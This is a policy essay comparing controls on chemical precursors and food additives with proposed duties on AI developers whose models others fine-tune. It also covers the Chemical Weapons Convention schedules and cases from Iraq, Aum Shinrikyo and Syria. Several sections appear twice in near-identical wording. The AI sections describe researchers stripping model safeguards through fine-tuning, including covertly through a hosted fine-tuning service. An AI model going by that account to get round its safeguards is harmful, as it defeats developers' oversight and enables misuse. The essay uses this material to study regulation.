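# Controls on chemical precursors and food additives as a precedent for restricting what users can do with AI models

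## What upstream controls are, and the proposal to use them for AI models

An upstream control is a rule or technical limit on the supplier of an ingredient, meant to affect what later users can do with that ingredient. Governments have long placed such controls on food additives and on chemicals that people can make into weapons, drugs or explosives. Some AI policy researchers now propose similar duties for the companies that build large AI models, so that people who later alter those models cannot easily use them to cause harm. Three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, drew the comparison with chemicals and food in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025).

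### Why governments regulate early in a supply chain

In the supply chain for bread, for example, a mill grinds wheat into flour, a bakery turns the flour into bread, and a shop sells the bread to a household. The mill is upstream of the bakery, and the bakery and the household are downstream users, meaning they receive the product and use or change it. According to *The flour milling industry*, by the trade association UK Flour Millers, 32 companies run the UK's 51 mills, and the four largest make about 65% of its flour. 99.8% of households buy bread.

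A government that wants to change what people eat can therefore regulate 32 firms instead of nearly every household in the country. The UK government chose to regulate firms to reduce the number of pregnancies with neural tube defects. Its *Summary of responses and government response* (2024) confirmed that mills would have to add 250 micrograms of folic acid to every 100 grams of non-wholemeal wheat flour. In Wales the duty applies from 13 December 2026, under regulations laid before the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

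Ministers exempted mills that produce less than 500 tonnes a year. They also considered exempting flour that makes up less than a tenth of a finished product, but dropped the idea mainly because the added complexity could have made the rules harder to enforce. The second exemption would have made a mill's duty depend on how food factories later used its flour, which would have removed much of the advantage of regulating at the mill.

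The same reasoning applies to a chemical plant. Suppliers are few, known to the authorities and often already licensed, and inspectors can visit their premises, whereas end users are many and mostly anonymous. But flour is easier to regulate than bomb precursors in one respect, because hardly any users want to evade the rule. Shoppers who dislike fortified flour can buy wholemeal, while someone who wants to build a bomb has a strong motive to get around the controls.

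### Five tools and four kinds of leak

Five tools recur in chemical and food law. *Listing* names the substances to which duties apply; a legal list with its own set of duties is called a schedule. *Buyer checks* require a seller to find out who the customer is and what they want the product for before handing it over. *Quantity thresholds* set an amount or concentration below which some duties do not apply, as with the small mills. *Conditions of use* allow a substance only for stated purposes or up to stated levels. *Records for tracing* let an inspector follow a product from one business to the next after something goes wrong.

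All of these lose some of their effect when users get round them. The lost part is leakage, and it has four routes:

- *Diversion* moves lawfully made or sold goods to an unlawful use. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*, reported an attempt that failed, when authorities used a UN system of advance export notices to stop three tons of a chemical used to make fentanyl.
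- *Substitution* is a switch to a different input that the law does not control, such as a close chemical relative of a newly listed drug precursor. (A precursor is a chemical from which someone can make a weapon agent, drug or explosive.)
- *Displacement* moves production or purchasing to a place or supplier with weaker controls, as when a buyer whom sellers refuse in one country orders from another.
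- *Reversal* undoes a protective change that the supplier built into the product, as when someone removes the substance that makes industrial alcohol undrinkable.

Substitution alone can involve many chemicals. For its 2024 review of drug precursors, the INCB, the UN's narcotics control board, collected reports of more than 500 incidents involving 147 different chemicals, of which less than 15% were under international control. This figure counts kinds of chemical, not tonnes, so it shows how few of the chemicals the international lists cover but not how much of the trade has moved to unlisted inputs. A control that people can evade may still be worth having if evasion is slow, costly or risky, so the extent of evasion matters more than whether it happens at all.

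### How AI models reach their users

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and whoever holds the weights can run, copy and change the model. A model is hosted if the developer keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and lets customers use the model over the internet, and open-weight if the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

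Fine-tuning changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone with the weights can do it. Some companies also let customers fine-tune models hosted on the company's servers, where the company can monitor, limit or refuse the work.

A downstream developer is someone who modifies another developer's model, by fine-tuning or otherwise. Training a foundation model takes far more capital than modifying one, so here too there are more developers downstream than upstream. Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands. By early 2025 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. A Microsoft service that permits modification grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023, though presumably not all of them modified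 a model.

A downstream developer can make a model riskier by adding capabilities. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use a search engine, and extra software around the model can let it act as an autonomous agent. Williams and colleagues rely on Davidson and colleagues, who in 2023 compared such enhancements with training a larger model. Most of the enhancements improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. An improvement made for a legitimate purpose can also help someone who wants to do harm.

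The other way to raise risk is to weaken the model's safeguards, the measures that make it less able or less willing to help with harmful tasks. A developer may train a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream developer may then override that training. Researchers have done this cheaply while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. Halawi and colleagues did it covertly in 2024 to GPT-4, a hosted model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A year earlier, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards. Users can therefore cause this kind of reversal by accident, which they cannot do with industrial alcohol.

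How much harm has followed is much less clear. In 2025, Williams and colleagues called verifiable cases of harm "surprisingly scarce" and suggested that this might be because harms are difficult to trace to a particular modification. They base their argument on what downstream developers have shown they can do, not on a record of harm.

### What the analogy borrows from chemicals and food

In an appendix, Williams and colleagues take one mechanism from each of three bodies of law and suggest an AI equivalent.

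Buyer verification comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs explosives precursors. Sellers must ask business customers about their trade and intended use to check that they have a legitimate purpose, and must report suspicious transactions. Private individuals may not buy the restricted chemicals at all unless their country runs a licensing scheme. By analogy, model developers might vet or license anyone who wants to modify a model significantly, and report suspicious activity. A faithful copy of the regulation would be stricter, and would start by barring private individuals from modifying the most capable models.

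Williams and colleagues borrow the idea of directions for use from American food law. They cite the preservative dehydroacetic acid, which US regulators permit only on cut or peeled squash, with no more than 65 parts per million remaining. *Food Preservatives*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the label to carry "adequate directions for use" so that food producers stay within the limit. The AI counterpart would be a set of safe operating parameters that the original developer gives to downstream developers.

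A numerical threshold is harder to set for AI models than for chemicals. A laboratory can measure a concentration of 65 parts per million. For models, a threshold could be based on measures such as the computing power or quantity of data used in fine-tuning, but Williams and colleagues concede that such thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary. These thresholds would also miss the small amounts of fine-tuning that are enough to remove safeguards.

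The third borrowed idea is tracing, which comes from the European Union's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002). Each food business must be able to identify its immediate supplier and its immediate customer, which the European Commission calls "one step back-one step forward". Shops need not record the final consumers. If an ingredient is contaminated, inspectors can trace it back to its source and forward into every product that contains it, and the supplier often has to start a recall. For AI, Williams and colleagues suggest that downstream developers might keep records of which model they started from and how they changed it, so that a regulator could work back from a major incident. Recalls transfer less well to AI, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but cannot call back weights that people have already downloaded.

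These mechanisms also deal with different people. Directions for use help honest downstream developers avoid causing harm by mistake, but do not stop dishonest ones. Buyer checks are meant to stop dishonest customers. Tracing happens only after the harm, though the prospect of it may make some people more careful.

### Seven duties for the original developer

In the paper's main text, Williams and colleagues give a longer list of seven types of duty that a government could place on the original developer to reduce the risk from later modifications.

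| Duty | What the developer would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Test whether modifications could raise risk, and take measures against those that could | Run evaluations that look for risky modifications |
| Monitoring | Watch how customers modify the model; report prohibited changes, cut off access, or both | Revoke access if a customer fine-tunes on data specific to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials |
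| Modification restrictions | Limit the changes that customers can make | Block fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training computation, or make extra checks first |
| Customer screening | Vet downstream developers before granting them the right to modify | Refuse a customer who has broken the rules with an earlier model |
| Buffers | Leave a safety margin for the modifications that customers are likely to make | Follow stricter safety practices before permitting certain modifications |
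| Licences and agreements | State which modifications the contract prohibits, and enforce it | Prohibit fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards |
| Information sharing | Tell downstream developers about the model | Make its capabilities and limitations readily available |

Several of these resemble controls on chemicals and food. Customer screening is a buyer check, the 10% limit is a quantity threshold, and the duties on licences and information serve the same purpose as a label. The seven do not include tracing. Williams and colleagues instead list record-keeping among the duties that a government might place on downstream developers.

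They see three advantages in regulating the original developer. The duties would indirectly reduce the risk from modifications, at least for some kinds of model, by keeping safeguards intact and denying bad actors access. The duties would also build on existing practice, since many developers already claim to monitor customers, limit fine-tuning and leave buffers in their safety assessments. Finally, they would keep the number of regulated firms small, which is also the argument for regulating flour mills.

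They also identify three drawbacks. The first is that a regulator with powers only over the original developer may be unable to act against a downstream developer who makes a dangerous change. A company barred from training on certain data could also evade the rule by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on it. Williams and colleagues note that one possible remedy is to hold responsible whoever has economic authority over the work. The second drawback is the burden on legitimate users. Developers who fear liability may forbid modification, which would stifle innovation and entrench the largest firms, and monitoring may require them to store customers' conversations for long periods.

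The last drawback seems to me the most serious for the analogy, because it concerns whether the duties would work at all.

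## What upstream controls are, and the proposal to use them for AI models

An upstream control is a rule or technical limit placed on an ingredient's supplier to affect what later users can do with the ingredient. Governments have long placed such controls on food additives and on chemicals that can be used to make weapons, drugs or explosives. Some AI policy researchers now propose similar duties for companies that build large AI models, so that people who later alter those models cannot easily use them to cause harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the comparison with chemicals and food directly.

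### Why governments regulate early in a supply chain

In bread production, for example, a mill grinds wheat into flour, a bakery bakes it into bread, and a shop sells the bread to a household. The mill is upstream of the bakery. The bakery and the household are downstream users, which means they receive the product and use it or change it. According to *The flour milling industry*, by the trade association UK Flour Millers, 32 companies run the UK's 51 flour mills, and the four largest make about 65% of its flour. Downstream, 99.8% of households buy bread.

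A government that wants to change what people eat can deal with 32 milling firms or with nearly every household in the country. The UK government chose the firms, and its *Summary of responses and government response* (2024) confirmed that mills would have to add 250 micrograms of folic acid to every 100 grams of non-wholemeal wheat flour, to reduce the number of pregnancies with neural tube defects. In Wales the duty applies from 13 December 2026, under regulations that went before the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

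Ministers exempted mills that produce less than 500 tonnes a year. They also considered exempting flour that makes up less than a tenth of a finished product, but dropped the idea mainly because the added complexity could have made enforcement harder. The second exemption would have made a mill's duty depend on how a food factory later used the flour, which would have lost much of the advantage of acting early in the supply chain.

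The same reasoning applies to a chemical plant. Suppliers are few, known to the authorities and often already licensed, and inspectors can visit their premises, whereas end users are many and mostly anonymous. But flour is easier to regulate in one respect. Hardly anyone downstream wants to evade the rule, and shoppers who dislike fortified flour can buy wholemeal, while someone who wants to build a bomb has a strong reason to look for a way around chemical controls.

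### Five tools and four kinds of leak

Five tools recur in chemical and food law. *Listing* means naming the substances that duties apply to; a legal list with its own set of duties is called a schedule. *Buyer checks* require a seller to find out who the customer is and what they want the product for before handing it over. *Quantity thresholds* set an amount or concentration below which some duties fall away, as they do for the small mills. *Conditions of use* permit a substance only for stated purposes or up to stated levels. *Records for tracing* let an inspector follow a product from one business to the next after something goes wrong.

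All of these lose some of their effect when users get round them. The lost part is leakage, and it has four routes:

- *Diversion* moves lawfully made or sold goods to an unlawful use. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal*, reported an attempt that failed, when authorities used a UN system of advance export notices to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor. (A precursor is a chemical from which someone can make a weapon agent, drug or explosive.)
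- *Substitution* is a switch to a different input that the law does not control. The INCB, the UN's narcotics control board, described in its 2022 report how closely related chemicals come into use after governments list a drug precursor.
- *Displacement* moves production or purchasing to a place or supplier with weaker controls, as when a buyer whom sellers refuse in one country orders from another.
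- *Reversal* undoes a protective change that the supplier built into the product, as when someone removes the substance that makes industrial alcohol undrinkable.

Most of the different chemicals that drug investigators now find are unlisted. The INCB's 2024 report drew on more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals, less than 15% of which were under international control. This percentage is based on kinds of chemical rather than tonnes, so it doesn't show how much of the trade has moved to unlisted chemicals. The amount matters more than whether any trade has moved, because a control may still be worth having if the ways around it are slow, expensive or risky.

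### How AI models reach their users

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model. A company can keep the weights on its own or a partner's servers and let customers use the model over the internet (a hosted model), or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model).

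Fine-tuning changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Anyone with the weights can do it. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but the company controls the servers, so it can monitor, limit or refuse the work.

A downstream developer is someone who modifies another developer's model, by fine-tuning or otherwise. Training a foundation model takes far more capital than modifying one, so this supply chain also has more developers downstream than upstream. Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands. By early 2025 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. A Microsoft service that lets clients modify models grew from just over 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023, though presumably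 not all of them modified one.

A downstream developer can raise risk by adding capabilities to a model. For instance, fine-tuning can teach the model to use a search engine, and extra software around it can let it act as an autonomous agent. Williams and colleagues rely on a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most of the enhancements it was more than five times the original amount, and for many it was more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The developer may have no bad intent, but an improvement made for a legitimate purpose can also help someone who wants to do harm.

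The other way to raise risk is to weaken the model's safeguards, meaning any measures that make it less able or less willing to help with harmful tasks. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a downstream developer may then override that training. Researchers have overridden such training cheaply while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues did so covertly to GPT-4, a hosted model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Qi and colleagues had found a year earlier that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safeguards. This is a form of reversal, as with industrial alcohol, except that a user can do it to a model by accident.

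It is much less clear how much harm has followed. In 2025, Williams and colleagues called verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce" and suggested this might be because it is difficult to trace a harm to a particular modification. They base their argument on what downstream developers have shown they can do rather than on recorded harm.

### What the analogy borrows from chemicals and food

In an appendix, Williams and colleagues pick out mechanisms from EU explosives law, US food additive rules and EU food law, and suggest an AI equivalent for each.

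Buyer verification comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs explosives precursors. Sellers must check that business customers have a legitimate purpose by asking about their trade and intended use, and must report suspicious transactions. Private individuals may not buy the restricted chemicals at all unless their country runs a licensing scheme. By analogy, model developers might vet or license anyone who wants to modify a model significantly, and report suspicious activity. A faithful copy of the regulation would be stricter, because it would start by closing the most capable models to private modifiers.

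The idea of directions for use comes from US food law. Williams and colleagues cite the preservative dehydroacetic acid, which US regulators permit only on cut or peeled squash, with no more than 65 parts per million remaining. Federal regulations, collected online in the eCFR's *Food Preservatives*, require the label to carry "adequate directions for use" so that food producers stay within the limit. The AI counterpart would be a set of safe operating parameters that the original developer gives to downstream developers.

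It is hard to choose a number to put on the label for a model. A laboratory can measure 65 parts per million, but the candidates for models include the computing power or the quantity of data used in fine-tuning, and Williams and colleagues concede that thresholds based on these would be somewhat arbitrary. Such thresholds would also miss small amounts of fine-tuning, which can be enough to remove safeguards.

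The precedent for tracing is the European Union's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002). It requires each food business to be able to identify its immediate supplier and immediate customer, which the European Commission sums up as "one step back-one step forward". Shops do not have to record the final consumers. If an ingredient is contaminated, inspectors can trace it back to its source and forward into the products that contain it, and the supplier often has to start a recall. Williams and colleagues suggest that downstream AI developers might keep records of which model they started from and how they changed it, so that a regulator could work back from a major incident. Recalls carry over less well to AI, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

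These mechanisms also target different people. Directions for use help honest downstream developers avoid causing harm by mistake, but they do nothing to stop dishonest ones. Buyer checks are meant to stop dishonest customers. Tracing happens only after the harm, though the prospect of it may make some people more careful.

### Seven duties for the original developer

In the main text of their paper, Williams and colleagues give a longer list of seven types of duty that a government could place on the original developer to reduce the risk from later modifications.

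| Duty | What the developer would have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | Test whether modifications could raise risk, and take measures against those that could | Run evaluations that look for risky modifications |
| Monitoring | Watch how customers modify the model; report prohibited changes, cut off access, or both | Revoke access if a customer fine-tunes on data specific to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials |
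| Modification restrictions | Limit the changes that customers can make | Block fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training computation, or make extra checks first |
| Customer screening | Vet downstream developers before granting them the right to modify | Refuse a customer who broke the rules when modifying an earlier model |
| Buffers | Leave a safety margin for the modifications that customers are likely to make | Follow stricter safety practices if certain modifications are to be allowed |
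| Licences and agreements | State which modifications the contract prohibits, and enforce it | Prohibit fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards |
| Information sharing | Tell downstream developers about the model | Make its capabilities and limitations readily available |

Several of these resemble controls on chemicals and food. Customer screening is a buyer check, the 10% limit is a quantity threshold, and the duties on licences and information serve the same purpose as a label. The seven do not include tracing. Williams and colleagues instead list record-keeping among the duties a government might place on downstream developers.

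They see three advantages in regulating the original developer. The duties would indirectly reduce the risk from modifications, at least for some kinds of model, by keeping safeguards intact and denying bad actors access. The duties would also build on existing practice, since many developers already claim to monitor customers, limit fine-tuning and leave buffers in their safety assessments. Finally, as in the flour-mill example, the number of regulated firms would stay small.

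One drawback is that a regulator with powers only over the original developer may be unable to act against a downstream developer who makes a dangerous change. A company that may not train on certain data could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on it. Williams and colleagues note that a possible remedy is to hold responsible whoever has economic authority over the work. Legitimate users would also be worse off. Developers may respond by forbidding modification outright, which would stifle innovation and entrench the largest firms, and monitoring may require them to store customers' conversations for long periods.

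The most serious problem for the analogy is that the duties might not work. Many are impractical for open-weight models, because the developer cannot revoke users' access. Even with a hosted model, no developer can foresee every risky modification, and some customers may evade the controls, as Halawi and colleagues did. Williams and colleagues still expect upstream regulation to be necessary. They advise governments to monitor how well it works and to add duties for some downstream developers if harm continues.

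The paper's appendix describes what the chemical and food rules require but gives no evidence of how well those rules have worked. The omission matters because legislators wrote the explosives law it cites, a 2019 European Union regulation, to fix an earlier one. In the regulation's preamble, the EU credited its 2013 rules with helping to reduce the threat, but found that they had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". Judging how far such controls have reduced harm, and for how long, requires examining their record in particular markets.

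## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its lists of precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and regulates the chemicals used to make them. It opened for signature in January 1993, took effect on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. An inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that members comply. Few controls on supply combine such wide membership with a right to enter factories, so the treaty is a favourable test of this kind of control. It is also a hard test, because some of the buyers have been governments at war.

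### A ban defined by purpose

The treaty contains a ban and a set of lists, and the ban applies whether or not a chemical is listed. Under OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. Precursors include reactants used at any stage of producing a toxic chemical.

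Under the Convention, a drum of solvent that would be an ordinary good in a paint factory can count as a chemical weapon if it is held for a weapons programme. When Syria joined the treaty in 2013, it declared more than 100 tonnes of isopropanol among its chemical weapons materials, although this common solvent appears on none of the treaty's lists.

A ban based on purpose covers newly invented chemicals, but purpose is hard to observe. The treaty's reference to quantities helps a little, since a government that claims to hold a nerve agent for testing gas masks would struggle to explain a stock of fifty tonnes. But no inspectorate could check the purpose of every toxic chemical in world trade, so the treaty's second layer lists the chemicals that members must report and open to inspection.

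### Three schedules

The lists are called Schedules 1, 2 and 3. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter on the treaty's trade rules by two OPCW officials, point out that the schedules exist for verification and do not define what a chemical weapon is. The criteria for each list are in the treaty's *Annex on Chemicals*:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk for another reason, such as a close structural resemblance to a listed agent. They have little or no permitted use.
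- Schedule 2 is for toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 is for those that pose a risk but that industry may make in large commercial quantities.

A chemical's schedule thus depends on its commercial importance as well as its danger. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have both been used as weapons, but the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains that they are in Schedule 3 because manufacturers use them to make plastics and farm chemicals. Triethanolamine, also in Schedule 3, is an ingredient of shampoo. The drafters accepted the lightest duties for the chemicals that are easiest to buy in bulk, because stricter ones would have burdened a large part of the chemical industry.

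The convention comes close to prohibiting Schedule 1 chemicals. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Most production must take place at a single small facility that the government approves and the OPCW inspects. Narrow exceptions include one for laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine. Some of these chemicals have peaceful uses. Laboratories use saxitoxin to calibrate tests for shellfish poisoning, for instance, and in 1999 members relaxed the notice period for shipments of up to five milligrams of it.

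For the other schedules, duties begin once a plant site reaches a set threshold. Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals in part A and precursors in part B. The asterisk in part A marks BZ, an incapacitating agent that drug manufacturers also use as an intermediate.

| Chemical | Site must declare if it exceeds | Routine inspection if it exceeds | Activity that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, with asterisk | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year | Producing, processing or consuming |
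| Schedule 2A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Producing, processing or consuming |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Producing, processing or consuming |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Producing only |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Producing only |

The last column shows who must make declarations, which matters to anyone using the treaty as a model. Schedule 2 controls extend some way downstream, because factories that consume a chemical must make declarations, as producers do. Under Schedule 3, only producers must declare their sites. The treaty does not require a company that buys hundreds of tonnes from a domestic supplier to declare the site where it uses them, although national law may.

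Inspection is lighter for Schedule 3 too. Schedule 2 sites get 48 hours' notice of a visit that can last 96 hours, while Schedule 3 sites get 120 hours' notice of a visit that can last 24, unless both sides agree to extend it. The OPCW picks Schedule 3 sites at random, with weights for geography and risk. For Schedule 3 and unlisted organic chemicals together, no country receives more than three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and a country with 1,000 can receive at most 20, or one for every 50 sites.

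Without separate rules for mixtures, manufacturers might have to declare products such as shampoo. According to OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form*, members need not declare a mixture in which a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical makes up 30% or less. A mixture containing a Schedule 2A chemical is exempt at 1% or less, and between 1% and 10% only if the annual amount stays below the threshold for inspection. Governments may set stricter national limits, and some do.

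### A plant that makes 150 tonnes a year

Suppose a plant makes 150 tonnes a year of one Schedule 3 chemical. This is above the 30-tonne declaration threshold, so the company reports to its government, which declares the site to the OPCW. The government must declare planned production at least 60 days before the year begins and past production within 90 days after the year ends.

The declaration identifies the site, its owner and its address, and the plant, its building and its main activities. It also gives the chemical's name, structure and registry number and the purposes of production. Members report Schedule 3 production in ranges, so the declaration places this plant in the lowest, "30 to 200 tonnes", and need not give the exact figure of 150 tonnes. Separately, the government adds the plant's output to its national totals for production, imports and exports of that chemical.

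The plant is not open to routine inspection under Schedule 3, because its output is below 200 tonnes. That would change if the company planned to make 210 tonnes next year, or if a second plant on the same site made another 60 tonnes of the same chemical. Inspectors might still visit the site for other reasons, for example if it makes large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. Any member state can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member's territory, whatever the tonnage.

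So the OPCW would know that the plant exists, where it is and roughly how much it makes, but would not normally check these details. If the plant sold its whole output to one domestic customer, the declaration would mention the sale only as part of the stated purpose of production, and would not have to name the buyer.

### Exports and end-use certificates

The treaty is stricter about trade with states that have not joined (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan). Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members. Both sides must notify the OPCW 30 days beforehand, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on to a third state. Since 29 April 2000, members have also had to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other, except for some weak mixtures and consumer goods.

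Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to non-members, but the exporting government must first obtain an end-use certificate from the receiving state. It has five items:

1. a promise to use the chemicals only for purposes that the treaty permits;
2. a promise not to transfer them again;
3. their types and quantities;
4. their end use or uses;
5. the names and addresses of the end users.

The certificate is a buyer check between governments. It may deter a private company that hopes to divert a shipment, because the company's own government has named it in a document. But if the government itself runs the weapons programme, the certificate comes from the party the exporter most needs to check. The treaty requires exporting states to take the measures necessary to ensure lawful use. The certificate is only one of these measures, and the treaty lets states decide what else to do.

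These rules also gave non-members a reason to join, since staying out meant losing access to Schedule 2 chemicals. The drawback is that the restrictions lapse when a state joins, whatever its intentions. Syria joined in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus.

Among members, the main safeguard is that exporting and importing countries each declare their annual trade and the OPCW compares the figures. The figures often disagree, which Rautenbach and Kumar call a long-standing issue. Most discrepancies have ordinary causes, such as a ship that leaves in December and arrives in January, an official who writes tonnes for kilograms, or a comma that marks thousands in one country and decimals in another. In one example from the OPCW guidance, the exporting country counts mixtures above 10% concentration and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importing country counts only those above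 30% and declares 21. The different thresholds account for the whole 4.8-tonne gap. Because innocent mismatches are so common, a gap in the figures is weak evidence of diversion, and the declarations are more useful for reconstructing a suspicious trade than for finding one.

### What the Australia Group adds

Exporting countries began to coordinate well before the treaty. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and it became clear that Iraq had bought many of its materials from Western companies. Australia invited exporting countries to a meeting in 1985 to align their rules. The resulting Australia Group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. It is informal and has no inspectors. Participants agree on common lists and write them into their own export laws.

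The Australia Group's list of chemical weapons precursors includes some that the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules omit. The list also leads governments to require a licence before export, which the treaty's annual declarations do not do. An exporter can refuse to sell even to a buyer in a state that has joined the treaty.

*Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) criticises how the list is built. The list has 89 entries, each for an individual chemical with a name and registry number. The treaty's schedules list both individual chemicals and families, which are defined by a common molecular skeleton and the groups that may attach to it. A family can include chemicals that nobody has yet made, and the first family in Schedule 1 covers more than two million chemicals.

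Nearly all of those chemicals have never been made. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. The family entry puts little burden on industry and still covers an unfamiliar variant as soon as someone makes it.

Costanzi and colleagues compare how the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group treat one family of nerve agent precursors. A single entry in the convention's Schedule 2 covers ten related molecules, which exist in 84 known variants, such as different salts. The Australia Group list covers one of the ten, in two forms. In 2013 Syria declared 25 tons of a precursor that was covered by the Schedule 2 entry but was not on the Australia Group's list. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that Syria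 may have turned to it after struggling to obtain the listed one.

If they are right, the episode suggests that the export control made a government change its plans, but that a close substitute kept the weapons programme going. The family entry in the treaty did not prevent this, because Syria was not a member when it built up the stock.

The Australia Group lists chemicals individually because its lists are meant for export licensing staff and customs officers, who have little time and usually know little chemistry. They can look up a registry number but, unlike OPCW inspectors, cannot tell from a trade name whether a molecule belongs to a listed family. Costanzi and colleagues propose software that converts a name or number into a structure and compares it with every family on the lists. Their prototype returns results in seconds, but it fails on some names and numbers, and its interface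 suits chemists better than customs staff. Listing chemicals by family would be worth the effort in other markets too, since drug traffickers also commission chemicals designed to fall just outside the lists.

### How Iraq, Aum Shinrikyo and Syria obtained precursors

In the early 1980s, most exporting countries did not require export licences for the precursors to chemical weapons, so companies could lawfully sell them to Iraq. In 1984 the United States began to require licences for a handful of precursors bound for Iraq or Iran. Other governments followed with their own lists, but these did not match.

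The best-documented supplier is Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader. Dutch courts found that he had delivered more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor also used in inks and dyes, to Iraq while it was using mustard gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Supreme Court later took off six months. Some of his supplies came from the United States after licensing had begun there. Iraq started buying before the control existed, and suppliers later evaded it.

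Thiodiglycol is now in Schedule 2. A producer of large quantities would have to declare its site and accept inspections, and no treaty member would be allowed to ship the chemical to a state outside the treaty, as Iraq was until 2009. These rules might not have stopped Iraq's chemical weapons programme, because Iraq responded to tighter supply by building plants near Fallujah to make precursors itself, an option open to a government with oil revenue and chemical engineers.

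Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing about twenty people in the two attacks and injuring thousands. The sect did not need to import precursors. Investigators for a US Senate subcommittee reported later in 1995 that it had bought chemicals and equipment through front companies, which looked to suppliers like ordinary industrial customers.

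Japan had no such control on domestic purchases of precursors. The Australia Group, to which it belonged, covers exports, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had signed, was not yet in force. Japan's parliament passed a law on chemical weapons within weeks of the subway attack and another specifically on sarin.

It is less clear that the treaty alone would have caught the sect. Its sarin plant would have been illegal from the start, so the sect would not have declared it. As the 150-tonne example shows, a buyer of Schedule 3 chemicals has no site to declare. It might have helped to require sellers to ask who the customer was and why it wanted so much, as EU law now does for explosives precursors.

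Syria bought precursors both before and after these controls were introduced. In July 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that UK companies had exported several hundred tonnes of chemicals to Syria between 1983 and 1986, and that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents. The necessary controls were not in place at the time. When Syria later acquired the 25 tons that Costanzi and colleagues describe, a control list existed, but it was too narrow.

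The Belgian case came after Syria had joined the treaty. Three Flemish companies sent chemicals to Syria and Lebanon between 2014 and 2016, including 168 tonnes of isopropanol. Neither the schedules nor the Australia Group's list includes isopropanol, but the European Union had a separate list for Syria and required a licence for the concentrated form. The companies had no licence and said they had not known they needed one. In February 2019 a criminal court in Antwerp fined them and gave two managers suspended prison sentences of four and twelve months.

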